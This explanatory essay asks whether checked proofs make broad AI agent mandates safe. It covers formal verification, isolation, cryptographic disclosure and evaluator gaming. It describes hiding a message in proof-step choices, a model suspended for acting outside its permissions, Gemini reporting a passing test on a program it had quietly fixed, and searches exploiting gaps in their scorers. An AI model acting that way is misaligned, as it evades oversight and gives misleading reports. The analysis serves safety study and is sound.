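An agent rewarded only for proofs that the kernel accepts is working toward only part of what mathematicians want. It gets the same reward for a million lines that nobody can follow as for the one-page proof of problem 1196, so once it has the long proof, it has no reason to look for the short one. Rewarding brevity is not enough to fix this, since AlphaProof's training favored short proofs and many were still very hard to read.

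How much a proof needs to add to understanding depends on why somebody wants the theorem. An engineer who needs to know that an algorithm always terminates can delegate the whole task without reading the proof. A number theorist who hopes to use the method elsewhere should also ask for an explanation and set aside experts' time to read it. The kernel checks only the formal proof, so a better test of the explanation is whether a mathematician who has read it can use the idea to prove something else.

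## Deciding whether checked proofs make a broad mandate safe

If a kernel rejects bad proofs no matter who wrote them, it may seem safe to let an agent search however it likes and keep whatever passes. Written out in full, this argument has five premises:

1. Only a proof leaves the agent's workspace.
2. The checker rejects every invalid proof.
3. The formal statement is the one people intended.
4. Nothing else the agent does during the search matters.
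5. Having a true theorem does no harm.

If all five are true, people get either a correct answer to their question or no answer, and a broad mandate is safe. The conclusion needs every premise, because a single failure can cause harm even when the rest hold:

| Premise that fails | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Only a proof leaves the workspace | The agent attaches an English summary that overstates the theorem, and an engineer relies on the summary |
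| The checker rejects invalid proofs | A false theorem passes, as the Collatz "disproof" did in July 2026 |
| The statement is the intended one | The agent settles an easier question, as happened with Erdős problem 124 |
| Nothing else the agent does matters | The agent hands in a valid proof but has deleted a colleague's unfinished work to free disk space |
| A true theorem does no harm | The theorem provides a fast way to break a widely used cipher |

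Checking proofs with several up-to-date kernels makes it unlikely that an invalid one is accepted, and an expert can read a short statement to see whether it is the intended one. Lean can't help much with the other risks of a broad mandate.

Even without a summary, a proof can carry a message unrelated to its theorem. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, and the agent could write each step in two equivalent ways. The agent's choices could then encode 1,000 bits, enough for a message of about 125 characters, and the kernel would accept the proof whatever the message was. People who distrust an agent this much can keep the proof inside the workspace and release only the checker's verdict. They would still learn that the theorem is true, but mathematicians couldn't study the argument.

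### The case for trusting the checker

Researchers who work on *scalable oversight* look for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to read. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that Lean now offers one. Colleagues in Miranda's lab had worried that models write faster than anyone can read, and that students were becoming confident about results they could not explain. Miranda replies that a person can read just the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, and leave Lean's kernel to check the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has a short statement but an enormous proof.

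This division of labor worked even for the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Miranda thinks such methods will become more important as AI-written arguments get harder, because experts won't be able to keep up by reading them.

Miranda also admits that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, and that some true statements have no proof. The lack of a proof is harmless here, since an agent that finds none returns nothing. Miranda is less convincing in suggesting that mathematics could in principle express most of what people care about, even love. If it could, checking the question would be enough almost everywhere, but nobody has yet written a usable formal definition of even a much simpler idea, such as harmful advice.

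*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to what an AI system does in the world. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails, in a form anyone can audit. For a drug pump, the world model would describe how a dose changes the level of the drug in a patient's blood, and the specification might set a maximum level. The verifier would have to show that the pump's controller never raises the drug above that level, and how the controller was built or trained would not matter.

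Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of this kind because testing can miss rare failures. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

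Mathematics is the easiest case for this approach because a theorem about prime numbers needs no world model. But to get a guarantee about the agent, people would have to prove a different theorem, one that describes the agent's actions and their effects.

### Where proofs stop

Suppose a hospital wants a pump that never gives more than 150 units of a drug. An agent writes a control program and proves that it respects the limit:

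```lean
def dose (weight : ℕ) : ℕ := min (2 * weight) 150
theorem dose_safe (w : ℕ) : dose w ≤ 150 := by unfold dose; omega
```

The theorem holds for every weight, but Lean can't check whether the pump delivers more than the program specifies, whether a nurse types the wrong weight, or whether 150 units is too much for a particular patient.

Dickson's main objection to guaranteed safe AI, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), is that proofs are about systems of symbols, and engineers have never had a proof that a physical machine will behave well. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but this did not guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software.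 On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50 percent to about 40 percent.

A buyer would also need to know that the physical machine matches the one the proof describes, with no manufacturing defect or hidden change. Dickson concludes that a proof about a physical system must be accompanied by continual inspections. The need for inspections removes much of the appeal of a proof that anyone can check at home.

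Some of Dickson's examples are less convincing. Dickson says that proving a DNA synthesizer can never make anything harmful would require simulating whole human bodies for years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A commenter on the essay objected that the actual proposals include much narrower guarantees, such as a machine that can't produce certain listed pathogens. Checking against a list doesn't require simulating a body, though someone still has to decide which pathogens belong on it.

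Dalrymple and colleagues expected the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that a plan of n steps is safe in the model, then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee is 90 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. It is therefore weakest for agents that work unsupervised for a long time, the ones people most want guarantees about. Someone also has to estimate ε, because no proof can supply it.

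Their other, stronger reply is that any plan for keeping an AI system safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people examine them. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, accepts that verification is useful but thinks a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must then show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

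People who write formal proofs professionally have similar doubts. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* (2026) describes giving an early version of Gemini a sorting program with a deliberate bug and asking for a test. Gemini fixed the program, tested the fixed version and reported that it passed. An agent that translates a program into Lean can likewise fix a bug in the translation and then prove the translation correct, even though the original program still has the bug. The researchers still work on verifying AI-written programs because they think better tools for writing specifications and tougher proof checkers would solve much of the problem.

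In *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof*, Dougherty imagined an alien sending a one-gigabyte file that proves the Riemann hypothesis in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. Dougherty said that a proof nobody understands is only evidence and does not oblige anyone to believe the theorem. In November 2026, mathematicians received something similar from Alpöge and Claude. It was also only evidence, but repeated checks made it very strong evidence. Dougherty also warned that a mismatch between the specification and the world usually does more damage than one between the specification and the program, and that warning has held up better.

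Dickson predicted that AI would help with proving theorems well before it helped with modeling the world. AI has since made enormous progress on proofs, but proofs in pure mathematics don't test the part of the prediction about modeling the world. Although the objections about physical systems don't cast doubt on a theorem about primes, they do apply to the claims that only a proof leaves the workspace and that nothing else the agent does matters, because those claims are about real computers and the people who run them.

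### What the agent does besides proving

Epoch AI keeps the agent offline in its Erdős benchmark. It also runs Comparator in a second container with a clean copy of Lean, so the agent cannot tamper with the program that checks its proof.

If the isolation works, the agent can do little harm beyond using up its budget. The budget still needs separate attention because proof checkers can't detect overspending. Epoch AI's pricing mistake, for example, let some attempts cost nearly twice the $300 limit.

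A general agent may have much more access. A company might let it read staff email, change shared code, buy computing and use an employee's passwords, and then ask it to settle a conjecture. The kernel would check its proof exactly as before. Although the unit distance disproof was correct, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) disclosed that the company had suspended internal use of the model behind it after the model acted outside its permissions, and had later restored limited access with more monitoring.

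Checking an agent's output is therefore different from governing its conduct. A proof stays the same after the agent has finished, so anyone can check it at any time and reject it without loss. But if an agent sends a message or deletes a file, the damage may be done before anyone looks. Even with a perfect proof checker, people have to decide in advance what the agent can access, watch how it uses that access, and be able to stop it.

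Proof checking may make restrictions on an agent more important. If training rewards the agent only for accepted proofs, it gets the same reward whether or not it kept to its permissions, because the kernel doesn't check how the agent searched for the proof.

People could also use proofs to partly govern an agent's conduct, by requiring it to prove that each action satisfies a rule before taking it. This works best for precise rules, such as a ban on writing outside one folder. It works badly for the rule people often have in mind, which is not to do anything others would object to. A narrower rule can miss objectionable actions. For instance, a ban on deleting other people's files would still allow the agent to replace their contents with blank pages. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as a system's setting becomes more open-ended.

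A prover's isolation also depends on how people use it later. Hatfield-Dodds points out that a program that only answers questions becomes an agent once somebody repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries out the answers automatically. The same model could work on Erdős problems in a sealed container and later run somebody's servers. The container makes the work on Erdős problems safe, but that doesn't mean the model is safe elsewhere.

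### True theorems that can do harm

The premise that a true theorem does no harm is plausible for most pure mathematics. Cryptography is the clearest exception, because much of it relies on certain problems being hard to solve. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes longer. When the primes have several hundred digits, no published method can find them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, and one common kind of encryption depends on this.

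Nobody has proved that the problems this encryption relies on, such as finding the two primes that multiply to a given large number, are hard. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warned in September that AI mathematics might therefore break the encryption that protects messages and web browsing. A proof that some fast method always finds the two primes could be valid and still let its author read other people's secrets.

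On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for *post-quantum* cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They restricted access to the findings and did not disclose their methods or name the affected algorithms. Both decided to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

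According to the statement, these weaknesses "have always existed", but the discovery changed who could exploit them. Someone who knows the method can use it before others have replaced the weak algorithm. Access to even a correct result can therefore be dangerous, though the danger may pass once people have upgraded their systems.

The companies also argue for looking for such results because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act, and because people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive attempts to break them. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. According to the joint statement, Goldwasser also believes that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This is a good argument for doing the research, but it does not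 show that everyone should have the results at once, and the companies that quoted it kept their methods secret.

Even the news that a result exists can have effects. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings in which cryptocurrencies fell sharply and shares in security companies rose. Releasing only a checker's verdict would not have prevented these price changes, since investors reacted without seeing any proof.

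Secrecy also removes the main advantage of a machine-checked proof, which is that strangers can rerun the check. For a complete attack, testing is a partial substitute. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that such an attack is easy to confirm by running it and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. Outsiders could supply their own keys and test a company's claim without learning its method, though they would learn which algorithm was weak.

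### Three disclosures in five months

Anthropic had announced two earlier sets of cryptographic results, and it was much more open about those:

| Announced in 2026 | Effect on systems in use | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| July: attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher | None | A description of both attacks |
| November: a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems | None at present | Papers and Lean code, after cryptographers had seen the results |
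| December: weaknesses found by Anthropic and OpenAI | Some internet cryptography, but no immediate threat | That the weaknesses exist, but not the methods |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that the July attacks do not currently affect any production system. The November result, which concerns lattices, needed more judgment. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and several post-quantum standards rely on hard problems about a structured kind of lattice. Anthropic showed its results to several cryptographers on November 16, two weeks before announcing them publicly. Their assessment, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), explains why the theorem, though alarming, has no practical use so far.

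If n measures the size of each structured part of the lattice, the new algorithm takes about

$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

steps when the number of parts is fixed. For large n this grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. With n = 256, the power $n^{\log_2 n}$ is 2⁶⁴, while 2ⁿ is 2²⁵⁶. But the O in the formula hides a factor in the exponent, and here the factor is huge. CIRG says that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far below the real cost of attacking the smallest version of the standards. Older attacks are much cheaper, and those are already out of reach. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain security by adding more parts, so they never reach the sizes at which the new algorithm would be fast.

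Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advised people who use these standards to do nothing for now, since changing their keys in a hurry was more likely to cause a security problem than the theorem was. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon but does not know whether this will make the standards easier to break.

Lean could not have made these judgments. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) notes that a formally correct result may not match every published claim, and that a speedup for enormous inputs may be no use in practice. The kernel accepts harmless and disastrous speedups alike. To tell them apart, somebody has to know which systems use the mathematics, at what input sizes, and how quickly people could replace those systems.

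The danger of solving a problem is sometimes hard to see from its statement. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a conjecture that a standard puzzle in logic cannot be solved much faster than by trying every possibility. OpenAI refuted it, and CIRG reports that people have since used the refutation to devise slightly faster attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers. The conjecture is not about encryption, so someone screening problems for security risks could easily have approved it.

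### When people fix the goal

Someone who fixes the theorem and leaves the method open can make a good case for safety. An expert who checks the statement before the search begins can also ask what people could do with the answer. If the agent may prove or disprove the statement, the expert has to consider both outcomes, because showing that a problem is easy may be dangerous even if confirming that it is hard would be harmless.

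The remaining risks are mostly engineering problems. The agent needs an isolated workspace, a firm budget and no access to the checker. The proof should pass several kernels before anyone relies on it. With these precautions, safety depends little on whether the agent tries algebra or geometry, or whether it runs for one hour or seventy. Telling it which lemmas to try would make the search worse without making it much safer.

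One risk is that the proof of a harmless theorem may need a lemma that has dangerous uses. Nobody can review that lemma in advance because the agent hasn't found it yet. For most Erdős problems, this is unlikely to matter. For problems about how fast a computer can factor numbers or find short vectors in a lattice, it is sensible to keep the proof in the workspace until a cryptographer has read its main lemmas.

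Letting the agent choose its own methods is therefore reasonably safe when all of these conditions hold. The checker is necessary, but everyone else's protection while the agent works comes from the isolation.

### When the agent chooses the goal

If the agent also chooses its questions, people have to judge afterwards what each result means and what somebody could do with it. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October. At an hour each, judging them would take one person about 18 weeks of full-time work, and an hour is very little time for a research paper.

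A person could write the limits into the task, for example by asking for theorems that are new, interesting and harmless, but none of these words has a definition that Lean could check. Dalrymple and colleagues face the same difficulty with harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world and people disagree about borderline cases. Another AI model could screen the results, but its approval would not be a proof, so people relying on it would again have to trust a model.

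Limiting an agent's freedom makes it safer to let the agent choose its own goals. Restricting the subject helps considerably, because an agent that may pursue any question about primitive sets is less likely to find a weakness in a cipher than one that may pursue any question in computer science. It also helps to hold every result in the workspace until a person releases it, and to stop the agent when the queue of results grows longer than people can read.

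Checked proofs alone therefore do not make it safe to let an agent choose its goals, because safety depends on what the theorems mean and who should see them. Experts still have to judge those questions, but checked proofs give them more time to do so by saving them much of the work of looking for mistakes.

### Is each job already narrow?

A skeptic might reply that mathematics provides no evidence about broad mandates because each job is narrow. Epoch AI's agents, for example, are only allowed to prove or disprove a fixed statement. On this view, the results show only what nobody doubted, that agents do well on precise tasks with precise answers.

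The reply is right about goals. People chose nearly all the famous problems, so an agent's success on one is poor evidence about what it would do if it chose its own problems.

The reply is wrong about methods. Nobody told OpenAI's model to use number fields on the unit distance problem, and most mathematicians would have told it to prove the conjecture it refuted. When people cannot easily check a result, they often control the work by prescribing the steps, as a laboratory does with a written protocol. A proof checker lets them drop most of those instructions and still reject a bad answer. This widens the mandate, even though the statement at the top of the file is only one line long.

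The skeptic also has a point about access. In Epoch AI's test, the agent can pursue any argument but can affect almost nothing outside its container. Its successes are good evidence for giving agents freedom in how they reason, but no evidence for giving them passwords, a network connection or somebody else's files, which a proof rarely needs.

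## Using the method where a program can score the result

For some tasks outside formal proof, an ordinary program can take the place of a proof checker by testing the agent's output. How much a passed test shows depends on what the program measures.

### Objects that a program can check completely

The easiest case is a *self-certifying object*, one that contains everything a program needs to check the claim about it. Hadamard matrices, whose rows of 1s and −1s agree pairwise in exactly half of their places, are a good example. This one has four rows:

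```
row 1:  -1   1   1   1
row 2:   1  -1   1   1
row 3:   1   1  -1   1
row 4:   1   1   1  -1
```

Multiplying two rows place by place and adding the products shows how often they agree. For the second and third rows, the total is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, which means they agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians call such rows orthogonal.

The 668-row matrix that Alpöge's team found has 668 × 667 / 2 = 222,778 pairs of rows. This Python function checks all of them:

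```python
def is_hadamard(H):
    n = len(H)
    right_shape = all(len(row) == n for row in H)
    right_entries = all(x in (1, -1) for row in H for x in row)
    orthogonal = all(sum(x * y for x, y in zip(H[i], H[j])) == 0
                     for i in range(n) for j in range(i))
    return right_shape and right_entries and orthogonal
```

The function does about 149 million multiplications, which a laptop can do easily. It is also short enough that a skeptic can write another version from scratch.

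Finding the matrix was much harder. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026), in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*, worked out that it consists of a narrow border around an arrangement of four sequences, each with 166 signs. There are 2⁶⁶⁴ possible choices for the four sequences, a number with 200 digits. Alpöge's announcement gave the matrices but did not explain how the search worked. Egan and colleagues suspect, from statistical patterns in five of the twelve new matrices, that the search for those five was restricted to a special kind of sequence. They found no sign of this in the matrix with 668 rows.

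Outsiders can therefore be certain that the matrix is correct while knowing almost nothing about how it was found. But the method is undisclosed, so they can't apply it to the next case. The smallest multiple of 4 with no known Hadamard matrix is now 2,396, and the conjecture that one exists for every multiple of 4 is still open.

A counterexample can be self-certifying too. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near each point. If another polynomial map undoes the first, this determinant must be the same nonzero number everywhere. The conjecture, proposed in 1939, was that, conversely, every polynomial map with a constant nonzero determinant has a polynomial inverse.

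Alpöge announced a counterexample on July 19, 2026. As Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, writes it out, it sends (x, y, z) to these three values:

$$\begin{aligned}
f_1&=(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\
f_2&=y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\
f_3&=2x-3x^2y-x^3z
\end{aligned}$$

A program has to compute two things. It first takes the nine partial derivatives and expands the determinant. Every term that contains a variable cancels, which leaves −2. This covers all the infinitely many points at once, because it is an exact calculation with the formulas and not a test at sample points. The program then substitutes three points:

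$$\left(0,0,-\tfrac14\right),\quad \left(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}\right),\quad \left(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}\right).$$

All three points map to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for example, f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) to three different points, so there is no inverse and the conjecture is false.

A day after the announcement, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed both calculations in the proof assistant Isabelle. It also proved that adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case is still open, and Liu says it is the one experts mostly care about.

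Because the map is short, mathematicians could study it immediately. Gao recounts that one built an infinite family of similar maps the next day, and another had a geometric explanation by July 23. The map comes from the tangent lines of a plane curve. Three of these lines pass through a typical point of the plane, which is why three inputs can share an output.

Such simple checks work only for claims that something exists. If a search for a matrix with 2,396 rows fails, one may still exist.

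### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The function `is_hadamard` returns only true or false, so a search that uses it gets no hint of whether it is close. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, from which AlphaProof Nexus borrowed its way of choosing among unfinished proofs, work with a numerical score. They repeat a simple loop:

1. An *evaluator*, a program that a person usually writes, runs each candidate program and scores the result.
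2. A language model receives some of the better programs and writes variations on them.
3. The evaluator scores the variations, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* why it can help to vary programs instead of varying the objects directly. Many elegant objects have a short description as code, so a search among programs can skip an enormous number of messy objects. When no short description exists, AlphaEvolve can vary programs that search for the object. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, so one slow call to a language model leads to quick tests of millions of candidates.

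FunSearch varies a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needs millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve varies whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples.

One of AlphaEvolve's results is about the kissing number, the largest number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, where the balls are circles, the number is six. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 balls until AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

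The evaluator for this problem places each ball, with radius 1, against the central one. Two balls overlap if the distance d between their centers is less than 2, and the evaluator then adds a penalty of 2 − d. With seven coins spaced evenly around an eighth, neighboring centers are about 1.74 apart, so the seven penalties total about 1.85. Six evenly spaced coins give a penalty of zero. The penalty shows whether a change has brought the arrangement closer to fitting, which a count of legal arrangements would not. Computers round their numbers, so the team accepted a penalty below about 10⁻²⁰ and then used a theorem to show that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

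The team tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have found any one of these results in a few months, but the team got comparable results in a day or two in fields where many of them were not experts.

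*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that independent sampling, in which the model writes many programs without building on earlier ones, can often match evolutionary search while using a fraction of the tokens. Much of the method's success may therefore come from a good evaluator and many attempts, rather than from the evolutionary part of the loop.

A good score also covers only the cases tested, so a general claim still needs a proof. In one project, AlphaEvolve looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in finite number systems based on a prime. It found a three-dimensional construction that worked for all the primes tested. Gemini Deep Think then proved a formula for the set's size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it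 themselves.

### Gaps in the evaluator

An evaluator accepts anything its author forgot to rule out. If someone deletes the `right_entries` test from `is_hadamard`, a table of zeros passes, because all its products are zero. A mathematician would never submit that table, but a search that keeps whatever scores highest may well find it.

This happened to Georgiev and colleagues on the first problem they tried, which was to find a function that makes a certain ratio of integrals large. Their evaluator approximated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve kept finding wildly irregular functions for which the approximation was badly wrong, and which therefore got impossibly high scores. The team would now allow only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of intervals, so that the search could not use such irregular functions.

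Similar gaps have appeared in software research. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules about which parts of a text a language model should drop from its working memory when space runs out. The evaluator never checked whether the parts to keep would fit in the available space, so a program that did nothing scored well. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a search for better ways to manage a cache, which produced programs that seemed to beat a standard method by 3 to 5.1 percent. Part of the gain came from the programs under-reporting how much memory they used for their own records, a figure the evaluator did not verify.

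A single program that exploits the evaluator can ruin an entire search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the search favors such a program as a starting point for new variations because of its inflated score, so the same trick spreads through the collection. The paper proposes having a second agent read each high-scoring program and exclude any that uses such a trick. This should catch many tricks, though the second agent can miss some, as Aletheia's built-in checker did.

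A better remedy in mathematics is to use a fast score during the search and an exact check at the end. In *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to improve the best known arrangements in 19 different dimensions. In 25 dimensions the improvement was a single ball, from 197,579 to 197,580, and a rounding error could easily have produced a false gain of that size. They therefore checked their results with exact whole numbers and fractions, or with arithmetic that tracks the largest possible rounding error.

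Lean's kernel has an advantage over most evaluators because thousands of people rely on it and many look for its faults. An evaluator is usually new code written for one task, and the search may be its first serious test.

### How the guarantee weakens

Even an evaluator without gaps may establish less than people want to know. Suppose a company packs pipes 1 cm across into a crate whose end is a 10 cm square. Ten straight rows of ten hold 100 pipes. Staggered rows sit closer together, and an agent that mixes staggered and straight rows can fit 106. The agent submits a list of 106 positions, and a program confirms that no two pipes overlap and none sticks out.

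If the company asked whether 106 pipes fit, this check answers the question, just as multiplying the rows shows whether a table is a Hadamard matrix.

If the company asked for the largest possible number, the same list would give only a *bound*. The answer is at least 106, but to rule out 107 somebody would have to prove that every arrangement of 107 fails. Most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are bounds. It found an arrangement of 593 balls in 11 dimensions, which other AI agents later raised to 604. The best proven upper limit that Georgiev and colleagues list is 868. According to Yang and colleagues, mathematicians know the exact kissing number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

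If the company wants the packing that best survives a truck journey, the program has to simulate the journey, and the winning packing is the one that does best in the simulation. If the simulation treats the pipes as rigid, it will never show the bottom row bending, however carefully somebody checks the code. A bound is still true of pipes and crates, but a simulated score applies to the real journey only to the extent that the simulation resembles it.

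*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes this problem in a search for arrangements of solar panels that collect more energy than a flat roof. A language model wrote programs that generate shapes, and a physics simulator calculated how much energy each shape would collect in a day. The first high-scoring design was about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of its panels floated in the air. A coding agent added a test that every panel connects to the ground. The next top designs contained slivers less than a millimeter wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The simulator traced light in discrete steps and missed surfaces this close together, so it let light pass through solid panels and counted the same light several times.

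After more repairs, the best design collected 2.9 percent more energy, at equal panel area, than an open cube that people had designed in 2012. This figure is much more believable than the first one, but it still comes from a simulation of one day, June 21, in Boston, which counts only direct sunlight and leaves out some electrical losses. On a cloudy day in March, the cube might well do better. The repairs removed only the tricks that somebody had noticed, and a minor error in the simulator could explain a gain as small as 2.9 percent.

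AlphaEvolve's industrial results need the same care. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system improved a neural network that plans how to run an electricity grid. The share of the network's plans that respect the grid's limits rose from 14 percent to over 88 percent. Google's Pushmeet Kohli says more cautiously that AlphaEvolve has shown, "in simulations", the potential to stabilize power grids.

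The evidence is stronger for a rule that AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, because it comes from machines doing real work. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered, on average, 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity, a far smaller number than the one for the grid.

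## Using the method where the result must be observed

Google could test AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule by running it in its own data centers. Most scientific claims must be tested by observation, because calculation alone can't show whether a drug works or a compound forms. An agent can still search freely and submit whatever passes, as it does in mathematics, but how well this works depends on the test.

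### What makes Lean a good checker

Lean's kernel suits AI agents because it is fast, uses little compute, gives a pass-or-fail result that nobody has to interpret, is independent of the proof's author, and is hard to game.

Tests in other fields usually lack some of these properties:

| Test | Cost and speed | Decisive? | Independent of the author? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, on a proof | Minutes or hours of computing | Yes, for the formal statement | Yes | Yes, apart from rare faults |
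| The weather, on a hurricane forecast | Cheap, within days | For one storm, but comparing two models takes a season or more | Yes | Yes |
| X-ray diffraction, on a new compound | Hours of furnace and instrument time | Often not, because two structures can give similar patterns | Only if somebody else analyzes the pattern | Partly |
| A clinical trial, on a drug | Very expensive, often years | Seldom after one trial | Only with safeguards, such as hiding who received the drug | Partly |
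| A benchmark, on a model's honesty | Minutes or hours of computing | For the benchmark, but not for behavior in real use | If a separate program does the scoring | No, because a model can learn the test |
| Experts, on a research proposal | Hours of scarce time | No, because experts disagree | Yes, if they don't know who wrote it | No, because good writing can hide a weak idea |

### Why breadth costs more with a noisy test

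Suppose an agent tests 1,000 compounds to see whether they kill a certain bacterium, and 10 of them do. The experiment detects a real effect 80 percent of the time, which statisticians call its power. It also gives a positive result for 5 percent of the compounds that have no effect, which is its false-positive rate. The agent will report about 8 real findings (0.8 × 10) and 50 false ones (0.05 × 990), so only about 14 percent of its findings will be right.

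In general, if the agent tries N hypotheses, T of them are true, and the false-positive rate is α, then

$$\text{share of findings that are right}=\frac{\text{power}\times T}{\text{power}\times T+\alpha\,(N-T)}.$$

The table keeps the number of true hypotheses at 10 and the power at 0.8:

| Hypotheses tried | False-positive rate | True findings | False findings | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
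| 100 | 5% | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 8 | 499.5 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 8 | 10 | 44% |

The top row could describe a chemist who tests only the 100 most promising compounds. In the rows below it, none of the additional compounds work. That is an extreme case, but a wider search usually includes less likely hypotheses, and each one is another chance for a false finding.

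With a sound kernel, α is zero, so every accepted theorem is correct no matter how many conjectures the agent tries. Real kernels have rare faults, but extra attempts still add almost no false results. If the agent relies on a noisy test instead, each failed attempt makes its successes less believable, so readers need to know how many hypotheses it tried before they can trust any of its findings.

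There are two standard remedies, and neither requires a great many more measurements. The agent can lower the false-positive rate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, which for many common statistical tests takes two to two and a half times as many measurements without losing power. Or it can run the 5 percent test on everything and repeat it on whatever passed. A second test of the 58 or so findings would leave about 6 true ones and 2 or 3 false ones, so roughly 72 percent would be right.

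Both remedies assume that false positives come from chance. If a contaminated reagent makes a harmless compound look deadly, the compound will pass every repeat of the test, and more data will make people more confident in the mistake. Repeating the test in a second laboratory with its own reagents helps much more than repeating it in the first, just as rechecking a proof with a separately written kernel helps more than rechecking it with a copy of the same kernel.

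### Forecasts that the weather soon checks

Hurricane forecasting has most of Lean's advantages. A model's forecast gives a storm's expected position for each of the next several days. Anyone can later measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions, and average it over many forecasts. Because the forecast is published first, nobody can adjust it to fit the outcome, and nobody can change the storm's path to make the forecast more accurate.

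Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) compares Google DeepMind's hurricane model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. Through September 6 of the 2026 season, the model predicted storms' paths better, by as much as 30 percent at five days, and did about as well on their strength. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models.

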